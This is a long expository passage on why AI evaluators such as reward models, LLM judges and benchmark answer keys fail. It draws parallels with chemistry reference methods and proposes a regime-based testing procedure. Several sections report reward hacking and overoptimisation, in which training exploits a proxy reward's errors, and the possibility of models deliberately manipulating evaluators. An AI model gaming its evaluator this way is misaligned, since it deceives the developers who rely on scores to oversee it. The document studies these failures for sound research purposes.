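An evaluator's errors can do harm even when the outputs stay fixed. Suppose that a developer has 1,000 candidate answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The true quality of the answers and the evaluator's random error both follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for how much the winner's score overstates its quality on average:

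$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_N$$

Here $h^2$ is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true quality, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores, and $\kappa_N$ is the average of the largest of $N$ draws from a standard bell curve. In this example $h^2$ is 1/2, $\sigma$ is √2 and $\kappa_N$ is 3.24, so the overstatement is 2.29. The winning score averages 4.58, and half of that is error. Choosing by score still helps, because the winner's true quality averages 2.29, compared with 0 for a random answer.

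Suppose that ten of the 1,000 answers belong to a regime in which the error has a standard deviation of 3. The evaluator's typical error over all the answers rises by only 4 percent, but the winner comes from this regime just over half the time, and when it does, its true quality averages only about 0.6. If the regime still makes up 1 percent of the answers, the winner comes from it about 14 percent of the time with 100 candidates and about 98 percent with 10,000. The more candidates a developer considers, the more the result depends on the evaluator's worst regime, which barely affects the overall accuracy figure.

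Bias has a similar effect. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) points out that when candidates have different biases, selection partly favours the one with the most favourable bias. Its examples include a 1969 sale of oil leases in Alaska, in which the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a more extreme case, in which a model is highly accurate on average but the option it ranks highest has no benefit. Testing the model on held-out data does not reveal the problem, because those data contain the same mix of options as the training data.

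In drug discovery, docking programs fit each molecule in a library into a pocket on a protein and score the fit. The method is approximate, but fast enough to screen billions of molecules. *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024) describes how, as libraries grow, rare molecules that score well only because of flaws in the scoring can dominate the top of the list. In a screen of 1.3 billion molecules against a protein called the σ₂ receptor, over 98 percent of the 100 top-ranked molecules had hydrogen atoms in the wrong places. Such artifacts almost disappeared below the top 100,000 molecules. The flaws also differ from one protein to another, so chemists cannot simply reuse a list of them.

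Rescoring the top molecules with a different kind of method can help if that method is suitable. On past results for nine proteins, rescoring lowered the ranking of molecules that do not bind while leaving true binders relatively unaffected. However, *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* finds that newer AI models, which predict the structure of a protein and a molecule together, do not reliably re-rank docking results.

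Larger screens can still be worth running. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* compares a screen of 2.6 billion molecules with one of 7 million. The larger screen led to more potent molecules and a higher hit rate among the best-scoring molecules, although chemists tested only 34 molecules from the smaller one.

Selection cannot introduce a kind of output that the model never produces. If a regime makes up a fraction $p$ of a model's outputs, the best of $n$ outputs comes from that regime with probability at most $np$. If the regime makes up one in 10,000 outputs and $n$ is 16, this upper limit is 0.16 percent. A map made before selection therefore remains valid, provided that testers looked for sufficiently rare regimes. No similarly simple limit applies when the model itself changes.

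### Training against a stand-in for the truth

Directly measuring the effect of training would require people to label outputs at many stages. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by treating a large "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked its scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

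They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one, whereas in reinforcement learning the language model itself changes. They measured how far the distribution of answers had moved from the original using a standard quantity called the KL divergence, and defined the distance $d$ as its square root. The gold score followed these curves:

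$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{RL}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and the method. With both methods, the gold score rises to a peak and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. According to the formulas, the gold score returns to its starting value at twice the distance at which it peaks for best-of-$n$, and at about 2.7 times that distance for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

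The random error in the 1,000-answer example cannot explain the fall, because with that kind of error alone a higher score always means higher expected quality. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in that data, the proxy may learn that longer is better without limit, and training may then lengthen the answers well past the point where this is true. Optimisation would then be changing a variable, answer length, much as chemists change the distance between atoms when they stretch a bond.

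A better evaluator delays the problem. Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$, and Gehrmann notes that reward hacking fell significantly when developers replaced metrics that counted overlapping words with metrics that compared meaning. The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion, but the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both.

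The gold model is a reward model with the same architecture as the proxies, so the experiment cannot reveal errors that the gold and proxy models share, just as comparing two programs that both run PBE cannot reveal the errors of PBE. Gao and colleagues also warn that their curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate an evaluator, which theirs could not.

Later work found the same rise and fall in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

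When the evaluator uses a rubric, a list of specific criteria for a good answer, a model's training score can also keep rising while its performance on other questions falls. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on medical questions improved at first on a separate, harder set of questions. Its score there peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the score it was training on rose to 72 percent. A similar model trained on science questions lost 22 percentage points from its peak within 600 steps.

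*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) adds a clearer account of the role of data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula. It uses a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies based on models with 0.6 to 4 billion. The improvement in the gold score grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons in the proxy's training data and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developers allow. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, further optimisation brings no further gain. More data raises this limit very slowly. If the relation held exactly, doubling the greatest possible improvement from 1,000 comparisons would take 1,000⁴, or a trillion.

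### Searching for an evaluator's failures

Testers can also look for a reward model's failures before they show up in training. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, introduced a method for this called REFORM. A language model writes responses that should clearly count as good or bad, and REFORM uses the reward model's own scores to steer it towards responses that the reward model scores wrongly. REFORM found both bad responses that scored too high and good responses that scored too low. The comparison methods, which made random edits or asked a language model to change particular attributes of a response, found the first kind but mostly failed to find the second.

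The reference labels for whether a response was still good or bad came from Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4, so they were less reliable than the reference values used in chemistry. Several of the published examples are also badly garbled, so some of the failures may be rare in practice.

Pathmanathan and Huang then searched for failures related to the most influential 5 percent of the training pairs, added corrected versions to the data and retrained the reward model. It became more robust on average across four kinds of wording change, although it did slightly worse on one of them. Accuracy on unaltered responses fell from 63.3 to 62.7 percent on one dataset and from 68.8 to 67.0 percent on another. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so the drops amount to about three and nine pairs and could be due to chance.

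Further training the existing reward model on the failures alone reduced its accuracy on the second dataset to 51.5 percent, barely better than guessing. Fitting density functionals to poison sets had a similar drawback.

REFORM finds examples of failure rather than their causes, so testers would still have to sort the examples into regimes. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, started instead with ten kinds of change that should not affect which of two answers is better. Five add noise to the prompt, such as typing errors or irrelevant text, and five alter the answers' wording, length, format or language. For each pair of answers, they compared the reward model's confidence in the better one before the change, $M$, with its confidence afterwards, $M'$. The size of the effect is

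$$\hat e = \frac{\text{mean}(M-M')}{\text{standard deviation}(M-M')}$$

To test whether chance could explain a loss of confidence, they randomly reversed the signs of the differences many times and counted how often the result was at least as large as the real one. They also corrected for the number of tests. Because the method compares each pair with itself, it can detect a loss of confidence too small to change which answer wins.

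Zang and colleagues tested 26 reward models on ordinary conversation. Their table lists at least one statistically significant loss of confidence for 22 of them, although their text gives the number as 21. The table also shows a strong common pattern, even though they describe the weaknesses as highly idiosyncratic. Translating the answers lowered the confidence of 22 models and replacing words with synonyms lowered that of 20, but lengthening the answers did so for only four. Many of the models are versions of Llama 3, which may explain some of the similarity. Even so, the pattern is an encouraging sign that regimes persist from one evaluator to the next. The effects were much smaller for mathematics and code than for conversation and safety.

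Zang and colleagues also tested whether these measurements predict training results. They chose five reward models with low risk and five with high risk, and used each to train two copies of the same language model, one on ordinary data and the other on data containing the kinds of change used in the tests. GPT-5 then compared the two copies' answers, with instructions to ignore style, format and language. The copy trained on altered data tended to do worse relative to the other when the reward model's measured risk was higher, with a rank correlation of −0.881.

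That correlation makes the prediction look more precise than it is. If every low-risk model had done better than every high-risk one, with a random order within each group, the correlation would have averaged about −0.76. The tests and the training also used the same collection of conversations and the same kinds of change. The experiment is good evidence that a known weakness matters when training data contain it, but it does not test whether the map would cover weaknesses that training uncovers.

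### How long a map of regimes lasts

Retesting an evaluator on the model's newest outputs can give a misleading result. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, studied verifiers that check one part of a task. In one experiment, a mathematics answer had to be correct and in the required format to succeed, but the verifier checked only the format. As training raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 42 to 98 percent, the chance that the verifier scored a random successful answer above a random failed one fell from 92 to 51 percent, close to guessing.

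The verifier had not become worse at checking the format. It still recognised 99.5 percent of format failures, but almost all the remaining failures were wrong answers in the right format. If $q$ is the share of failures that have the right format, even a perfect format checker scores only

$$1 - \frac{q}{2}$$

because it can only guess on those cases. As $q$ rose from 0.16 to 0.96, a perfect checker's score would have dropped from 92 to 52 percent.

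Acting on such a result can make a verifier worse. In an experiment on heart recordings, Cieślak and Łubiński retrained a verifier on new outputs, labelled by whether they succeeded at the whole task. In every comparison, the verifier became worse at its own part of the task on other kinds of output. Keeping examples of the old failures in the data prevented this. A test set drawn only from the latest outputs would therefore miss the kinds of output that the model has learned to avoid, even though a later model might produce them again.

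Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied repeated retraining of the evaluator in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and ran four rounds of training. In each round, the gold model labelled answers from the latest language model, and they trained a new proxy on those labels. After the first round, the gold score collapsed below its starting level when the KL divergence exceeded about 200. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at large KL divergences. Keeping the data from every round worked best, and averaging the old and new reward models worked less well. For most methods, the gains faded after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four.

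These gains were smaller than we would expect from simply extending the earlier curves. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, with a new proxy in each, would add $\beta d \log k$ to the gold score. Their formula implies that the highest achievable gold score would grow in proportion to $k$, though they expected this to hold only up to some maximum number of rounds. The comparison is not exact, because the most robust version of the experiment by Wolf and colleagues restarted from the original language model each time. When Wolf and colleagues continued from a model that had already overoptimised, new labels often failed to repair it, so a new proxy is most useful before the gold score has fallen far.

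*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes continuously adjusting the reward model using the internal activations of the model being trained. This could help the reward model stay accurate as the outputs change, but its errors would also change during training, so a map of them would go out of date sooner.

A map made before training can be used to choose among a fixed model's outputs, and probably also early in training. It should stay useful for longer if testers have varied features such as length well beyond the range of the model's present outputs, because training may push outputs past that range. Later in training, developers would need new reference labels before relying on the map. They would also need to update it at least each time they retrain the evaluator or start another round of training, adding new cases and keeping the old ones.

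They would also need smaller checks within each round. In *Rubric Dropout*, the decline began less than halfway through the run, so a check at the end would have come too late. The right interval will vary, but it is a clear warning when an evaluator's score keeps rising and the reference score on the same outputs does not. None of these training experiments followed individual regimes from start to finish, so they measured how far the average score falls but not how much of an old map remains accurate.

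## Errors and gaps in the reference data

In every comparison so far, a difference from the reference has counted as an error in the functional or the judge. That is valid only if the reference is right and the reference set covers the regimes where errors are worst. Chemists have found molecules for which neither condition is certain to hold, and AI researchers have found faulty labels on a much larger scale.

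### Two reference methods that disagree

For large molecules that attract each other weakly, chemists have two trusted reference methods, CCSD(T) and diffusion Monte Carlo (DMC). DMC represents the wavefunction with many random walkers, each a complete set of electron positions. The program moves, copies and deletes walkers until their distribution settles into the lowest-energy state. But a wavefunction is positive in some regions and negative in others, and the program needs the boundaries between these regions, called nodes, as an input. It usually takes them from a DFT or Hartree–Fock calculation and keeps them fixed, so wrong nodes lead to a wrong energy.

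The two methods usually agree closely for small molecules. Al-Hamdani, Nagy and colleagues (2020), in *Interactions between Large Molecules*, compared them on eight complexes with 48 to 132 atoms. Allowing for error bars, the results were within 0.5 kcal/mol of each other for five complexes but not for the other three. The table gives the binding energies of five of the eight in kcal/mol:

| Complex | Atoms | CCSD(T) | DMC | Smallest difference allowed by the error bars |
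|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two octadecane chains | 112 | 11.0 | 11.4 | 0.0 |
| Adenine on circumcoronene, a flat hydrocarbon | 87 | 16.5 | 15.0 | 0.2 |
| Two coronene molecules | 72 | 20.6 | 18.1 | 1.5 |
| A DNA base pair on circumcoronene | 101 | 28.7 | 24.2 | 2.9 |
| A C₆₀ molecule inside a carbon ring | 132 | 41.7 | 31.1 | 8.3 |

Size alone does not explain the disagreement, since the octadecane pair is larger than the coronene pair. A difference of 8 kcal/mol changes the predicted binding constant at room temperature by up to six orders of magnitude.

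The choice of reference also determines which density functional looks better. Al-Hamdani and colleagues tested two ways of adding dispersion to DFT. The D4 correction gave results close to CCSD(T), while MBD gave results close to DMC. A chemist with only one of these references would have chosen the correction that matched it, without knowing that the other reference would have led to the opposite choice.

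Smaller molecules show a clearer pattern. *Systematic discrepancies between reference methods for non-covalent interactions within the S66 dataset* (Shi, Della Pia and colleagues, 2024) compared DMC with CCSD(T) on 66 medium-sized pairs. The average difference was only 0.21 kcal/mol, but DMC gave stronger binding than CCSD(T) for pairs held together by hydrogen bonds and weaker binding for pairs held together by dispersion. The ratio of electrostatic attraction to dispersion accounted for 78 percent of the variation in the relative difference. At least one of the two methods therefore has a systematic error that depends on the type of attraction.

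For hydrogen bonds, most of the evidence suggests that the error is in DMC. Lambie, López Ríos and colleagues (2025), in *Nodal error behind discrepancies between coupled cluster and diffusion Monte Carlo*, improved the nodes for a pair of acetic acid molecules, which reduced the difference between the two methods from about 0.6 to 0.1 kcal/mol. Adding further terms to the coupled-cluster calculation changed very little. Nakano, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the impact of nodal surface optimization in fixed-node diffusion Monte Carlo*, improved the nodes with a less demanding method. On six hydrogen-bonded pairs, the average difference from CCSD(T) fell from 0.43 to 0.18 kcal/mol.

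The same improvement made almost no difference to six pairs dominated by dispersion, so the cause may be different for them. In *Understanding Discrepancies of Wavefunction Theories for Large Molecules*, Schäfer, Irmler and colleagues (2024) blame the "(T)" in CCSD(T), its estimate of the effect of moving three electrons at once. The estimate leaves out a term for how electrons screen each other's repulsion, which matters most in molecules whose electrons move easily. When they included this term, the calculated binding energy of the coronene pair fell from 21.1 to 19.3 kcal/mol, much closer to the DMC value of 18.1.

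That agreement could be partly a coincidence. The corrected method approximates CCSDT, which treats triple moves in full but omits quadruple ones. In *Intermolecular Interactions of Large Systems*, Fishman, Martin and Boese (2026) estimated the coronene pair's binding energy, converted here to kcal/mol, as 13.2 with single and double moves, 18.9 with full triples and 19.9 with an estimate of quadruples as well. Their CCSD(T) value is 20.7, so CCSD(T) seems to overestimate the binding energy by about 0.8. That leaves 1.8 of the difference from DMC unexplained.

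Fishman and colleagues suspect that DMC's nodes account for the rest. Nakano and colleagues' results count against this, but their molecules were much smaller and their method adjusted the nodes in only a limited way. The estimate for coronene is also indirect. The two highest levels are too demanding to run on it, so Fishman and colleagues scaled a correction from hexacene, a row of six benzene rings. The true value may well lie between the two references. *Brueckner Orbitals in Local Pair Natural Orbital Coupled-Cluster Theory* (November 2026) still refers to an "ongoing controversy".

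Experiments have not settled the question. Lambie and colleagues point out that measurements include the effects of temperature and solvent, which are hard to separate from the attraction between two isolated molecules. Until someone resolves the question, chemists can use these complexes to detect errors of 20 kcal/mol in a functional, but not to choose between two functionals that differ by 2 kcal/mol.

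### Cases that chemists leave out

Builders of reference sets can sometimes replace a doubtful value with a better one. For GSCDB137, Liang and Head-Gordon updated the values for many older sets, including S22 and several collections of water clusters. An older set of noble-gas pairs relied on a fitted formula that becomes inaccurate when the atoms are close together, so they replaced its values with coupled-cluster results. They also corrected many spin states in a set of metal atoms and removed seven sets because the reference values were not accurate enough.

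They were especially careful with molecules in which spin-up and spin-down electrons separate, as in stretched H₂. They first ran each molecule with the functional ωB97X-V and checked whether the calculation had found the lowest-energy solution. If it had not, they marked the molecule as difficult and examined it with a wavefunction method, κ-OOMP2. It helps distinguish symmetry breaking that is an artefact from the "essential" kind, which reflects real competition between several arrangements of the electrons.

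Liang and Head-Gordon kept molecules with essential symmetry breaking in the database only if the reference came from an experiment, from a form of CCSD(T) that lets the spins separate, or from a more accurate method. Otherwise, they dropped every reaction involving the molecule. The rule was sensible because an unreliable reference could make a good functional look bad. But the competition between electron arrangements that causes this symmetry breaking also causes static correlation error, so the dropped reactions probably include some on which common functionals do worst. The database may therefore have the least coverage of such reactions.

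Liang and Head-Gordon appear to have dropped few reactions. One source collection had 449 reactions, or 898 barriers counting both directions, and 876 barriers remained after they removed duplicates and spin-contaminated molecules. GSCDB137 also keeps some difficult cases, such as 202 reactions that move a heavy atom between molecules with several competing arrangements. But the older collections were already skewed towards molecules that coupled-cluster methods handle well, so the number of removals understates the gap.

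Liang and Head-Gordon also set aside three reactions in very strong electric fields because ωB97M-V had large errors on them with one set of technical settings. Here the problem was in the DFT calculation rather than the reference. They kept these reactions in a separate set for future study, so other chemists can at least see what the main results leave out.

Reference sets for AI judges have similar gaps. Ho and colleagues kept only papers whose reviewers largely agreed about soundness, and *JuICE* counts only errors that everyone who checked them accepted. These rules make the labels more trustworthy, but they probably remove many of the subtle cases where judges most need testing. Testers should therefore report that the judge's accuracy is unknown for the kinds of cases they exclude.

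### Labels from two groups of people

Even when one group of people agrees on the labels, another group might have agreed on different ones. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compares LLM judges with the human ratings in SummEval, a collection of 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers each rated from 1 to 5 on four criteria. The largest judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average ratings, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'.

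One crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers were not guessing. But the experts' ratings predicted the crowd's no better than the judge's did. Increasing the judge's size from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters raised its average correlation with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55, while its correlation with the crowd stayed near zero.

The two groups seem to have rated different things. Differences among the 16 systems that wrote the summaries accounted for 18 to 34 percent of the variation in the experts' average ratings, but only about 1 percent of the variation in the crowdworkers', no more than chance would produce. Differences among the original news articles accounted for 11 to 16 percent of the variation in the crowdworkers' ratings, so the crowdworkers may have been responding partly to the story itself. The ratings were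 meant to compare summaries, so the experts' ratings are more useful here, though Narayanan does not claim they are right.

Testers often check labels for reliability, meaning how closely a new group of similar raters would reproduce them. On coherence, the estimated reliability was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowd, where 1 is perfect. Both groups passed, and the crowd scored slightly higher even though its labels were less useful for comparing systems. Adding crowdworkers would have made the crowd's average more stable but no closer to the experts' view.

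The result also depends on how agreement is measured. On fluency, Narayanan found a correlation of 0.05 between the two groups. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, report −0.39 for the same comparison. On their measure, 0 is chance and consistent differences in level count as disagreement. Their two LLM judges also scored below zero on fluency. Haldar, Cho and colleagues suggest that their instructions may partly explain this, because the instructions penalised formatting problems and all the summaries were in lower case.

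### Answer keys that reject correct answers

Questions with a definite answer avoid the problem of choosing between groups, but the answer key can still be wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, and a solution counts as correct if it passes a set of automated tests. Three experienced engineers reviewed each problem before the set was released in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the model o3 did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each one and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them.

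Most of the flawed tests rejected working code. For one problem, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, although that name was not in the description. Other tests checked for features that the description did not include. The flawed problems make up at least 16 percent of the full set, and the best models were failing about 19 percent of it at the time.

Flawed tests can also reward the wrong ability. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions alone. In one of these, the model's written reasoning referred to the software's release notes, which contained the detail missing from the description. A model that had memorised the original fix could therefore score higher than a better programmer who had not seen it.

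OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation after an audit found similar flaws, as it describes in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Some tests accepted incomplete fixes. Human reviewers judged 249 of the benchmark's 731 public problems to be broken, and a review using AI agents flagged 200.

Answer keys written by experts can be just as unreliable. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes an audit of 230 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test across many subjects. The audit examined 98 questions on which a model's answers had been marked wrong, and attributed 86 of these rejections to errors in the benchmark, four to the grader and eight to the model. Without the faulty questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose from 47 to 79 percent.

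That correction probably goes a little too far, because the audit concentrated on rejected answers. If the key and the model had the same wrong answer, it would have counted as correct and nobody would have checked it again. A fair audit also needs a random sample of the accepted answers.

An LLM judge that relies on a faulty key can repeat its errors. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* estimates that about 30 percent of the answers one key marked wrong were factually correct. The paper also examines 26 correct answers that did not match the key. LLM judges with only the key gave them average scores of 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1, while judges with relevant facts from Wikipedia gave them 0.65 to 0.78.

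### Evaluators that are more accurate than the reference

Errors in the key matter more as evaluators improve. Suppose that a judge gives yes-or-no verdicts with true accuracy $a$, that the key is wrong on a fraction $e$ of cases, and that their errors are independent. They disagree on a fraction

$$ae + (1-a)(1-e)$$

of cases. The first term represents cases in which the judge is right and the key is wrong. If the key is wrong 5 percent of the time and the judge is 90 percent accurate, they disagree on 14 percent of cases, and the key is at fault in about a third of these. If the judge is 99 percent accurate, they disagree on 5.9 percent of cases, and the key is at fault in 84 percent of them.

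Now suppose another judge makes exactly the same errors as the key. It is 95 percent accurate but would score 100 percent against the key, while the judge with 99 percent accuracy would score only 94. Developers who chose judges by their agreement with the key would pick the worse one, and most of the better judge's apparent errors would be errors in the key.

This problem already occurs in practice. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) tested AI agents on research calculations in theoretical physics, using experts' solutions as the reference. At first, GPT-6 Astra seemed to get several problems wrong. When the experts looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions. After they corrected these, Astra's answers turned out to be right, and it had failed only one problem.

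Chemists have a better way to deal with an imperfect reference, because a molecule's energy has a definite value and the coupled-cluster hierarchy converges on it. They can estimate the remaining error from the size of the next correction, as Fishman and colleagues did for coronene. But the computation required by CCSDT(Q) scales as the ninth power of system size, so doubling the size of a molecule multiplies it by 512. This makes the more accurate levels impractical for the largest complexes.

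Many judgments that developers assign to AI evaluators have no such hierarchy. Essay graders can consult more people or more experienced people, but there is no proof that either brings them closer to a right answer, and sometimes there may not be one. If a model's judgment becomes better than the best experts', their labels cannot show by how much, because a correct verdict that the experts fail to recognise would look the same as an error.

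### Proofs, outcomes and discussion

A reference does not have to come from someone more capable than the model if checking an answer is easier than finding it. Anyone with a calculator can confirm the factors of a large number by multiplying them. A proof checker is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules, so it works just as well on a proof that no person could have found.

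Testers could use such proofs to measure LLM judges that read ordinary written mathematics. They could show a judge a written version of a proof the checker had accepted, and a copy in which one step no longer follows. This would provide references above human level, but only for claims that people can state formally, and the formal statement has to express what people meant. The tests in SWE-bench Verified ran correctly, but many checked for something the problem did not ask for.

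For forecasts, software patches and some other work, later outcomes can serve as a reference. An outcome does not depend on any grader's ability, so it can show that a model was right when the experts were wrong. But luck affects outcomes, so testers need many cases. And if people only carry out the research plans that a judge approves, they will never learn which rejected plans would have succeeded. Carrying out a random sample of the rejected plans would solve this, but it would be expensive.

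When neither proofs nor outcomes are available, experts can discuss their disagreements. The experts in SummEval rated the summaries twice, and could see each other's first scores before the second round. Narayanan reports that their agreement rose from 0.41 to 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They may have noticed things they had missed, or only moved towards each other's scores. But in *TASTE*, discussion alone did not increase agreement between researchers.

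Discussion seems most useful when one side can show the other a specific mistake. The physicists in *TheoPhysEval* could find the error in their own calculations, so they did not have to trust Astra's judgment. A person who disagrees with a model about the quality of an essay usually has nothing comparable to check. In such cases, a tester can measure only how closely a judge agrees with a particular group, and Narayanan argues that anyone who reports the figure should name the group.

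## Designing a test that finds where an AI evaluator fails

The evidence so far suggests a test with eight steps:

1. State what data the evaluator's developers trained and validated it on.
2. List candidate regimes, with a reason why each should cause errors.
3. Vary one feature at a time, from easy cases to extreme ones.
4. Collect reference labels separately for each regime.
5. Report errors by regime and by direction.
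6. Add cases that do not target any regime.
7. Keep some regimes out of any tuning of the evaluator.
8. Repeat the test when the evaluator or the judged model changes.

Researchers have tried most of these steps on AI evaluators, but usually only one or two at a time. No published study seems to have combined them all, so nobody knows how well the whole procedure would work.

### Choosing regimes and features

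When the training data are not public, as with most LLM judges, the tester can at least list the tasks, judged models and human raters that earlier validation covered. Alampara and colleagues propose an "evaluation card" for recording such choices and their limitations.

The tester should write down the regimes and the reasons for choosing them before collecting labels, because anyone who searches enough results for patterns will find some by chance. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they examined 22 groups of cases without correcting for the number of comparisons. If each of 22 ordinary regimes has an independent 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 68 percent. The tester should therefore use fresh cases to check any regime that looks bad.

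Length can be an unsuitable feature to vary, because people sometimes prefer longer answers for good reasons, and the correct score then changes by an unknown amount. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) describes a method for removing the effect of length from a judge's rankings. The method improved the rankings when the reference labels did not favour length, but worsened them on two datasets where the labels did. On one of these, it reduced the share of the best two answers found from 58 to 52 percent. GPT-4 had supplied that dataset's reference rankings, so they may have had the same bias as the judge.

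The same feature can also bias different judges in opposite directions. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three of five judges preferred longer answers, Claude preferred shorter ones and GPT-4o was almost neutral. One list of features may therefore be useful for many judges, but the tester has to measure the direction of the error for each judge.

Most experiments compare only two versions of a case, with and without the feature. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a more gradual scale in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*. They converted 44,785 problems into lists of numbers that represent meaning, and built a training set from the 2,000 problems closest to the centre of one cluster, so they could test models at increasing distances from the training data. Their models solved problems rather than judging answers, but a tester could use the same method to measure how far an answer is from a reward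 model's training data. The measure is rough, since a correct proof and a copy with one false step have almost the same meaning and would therefore be at almost the same distance.

Many versions of one case provide less information than the same number of different cases. Alampara and colleagues estimate that 100 nearly identical crystals, with a correlation of 0.99 between them, are worth about 14 independent test cases. If 0.99 is the correlation between the errors, the formula for a jury's effective number of votes gives about one. By the same formula, if errors on versions of the same plan had a correlation of 0.5, ten research plans in 20 versions each would be worth about 19 independent cases rather than 200. Rewriting a few plans is a good way to find out what causes an error, but measuring how common the error is requires many different plans.

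### How many labels a regime needs

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that an evaluator is right 92 percent of the time on 95 percent of cases and 52 percent of the time on the other 5 percent. Its overall accuracy is

$$0.95 \times 0.92 + 0.05 \times 0.52 = 0.874 + 0.026 = 0.90$$

With $n$ labelled cases, the 95 percent margin of error on an accuracy $a$ is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

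A random sample of 400 contains about 20 of the rare cases. The margin of error on the evaluator's accuracy for those cases is 1.96 × √(0.52 × 0.48/20), or 22 percentage points, so the true accuracy is probably between 30 and 74 percent. With 200 labeled rare cases, the margin falls to 7 points.

Dividing the 400 labels equally leaves fewer for the common cases. To estimate the overall accuracy, the tester weights each regime by its share of real cases, which gives a margin of

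$$1.96\sqrt{0.95^2 \times \frac{0.92 \times 0.08}{200} + 0.05^2 \times \frac{0.52 \times 0.48}{200}} = 0.036$$

The table compares three ways of using the 400 labels, with margins in percentage points:

| Common cases labelled | Rare cases labelled | Margin, common | Margin, rare | Margin, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 380 | 20 (random sample) | 2.7 | 22 | 2.9 |
| 300 | 100 | 3.1 | 10 | 3.0 |
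| 200 | 200 | 3.8 | 7 | 3.6 |

Moving 80 labels to the rare regime more than halves the margin there and hardly affects the overall estimate. The equal division makes the overall estimate somewhat worse, but the much better measurement of the rare regime is worth it.

Twenty cases would usually be enough to reveal a drop to 52 percent accuracy if the tester already suspected this regime and looked at it separately. They would not reliably reveal a smaller drop. An evaluator with 80 percent accuracy in the regime would typically make four errors in 20 cases, but one with 92 percent accuracy would make at least four about 7 percent of the time.

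Finding 200 rare cases means sorting through about 4,000 outputs. A program can do this if the feature that marks them is length or a missing source, but not if the feature is a subtle flaw in an argument. The tester also needs to know how common the regime is in real use. If it made up 10 percent of outputs instead of 5, the overall accuracy would be 88 percent.

An average score can hide large differences between models. Chen and colleagues trained five models, each on mathematics problems from a different difficulty level, and tested all five on every level. The models' average scores were nearly identical, but on each of the harder levels, the model trained on that level scored far higher than the others, and the gap grew with difficulty.

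The test also needs to record whether each error accepted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one. In the invented example, 200 labels in the rare regime would reveal about 96 errors. If 90 of them were wrong answers that the evaluator accepted, it would be much too lenient there. If the errors were evenly divided between the two kinds, its pass rate could be exactly right despite its poor accuracy. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge that agrees with the reference 90 percent of the time can make a model's score up to 10 points too high or too low.

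A density functional often errs in the same direction on different collections of molecules. *Statistically Representative Databases for Density Functional Theory via Data Science* (Morgante and Peverati, 2019) lists the average signed errors of ten functionals on noncovalent interactions in four databases. Each functional's average error had the same sign in all four. The databases share some cases, so this is weaker evidence than four separate tests would be.

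### Correcting the judge's overall score

Testers often have a few hundred reference labels and many thousands of judge scores. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two. With $N$ unlabelled outputs and $n$ labelled ones, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde s_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j - \tilde s_j)$$

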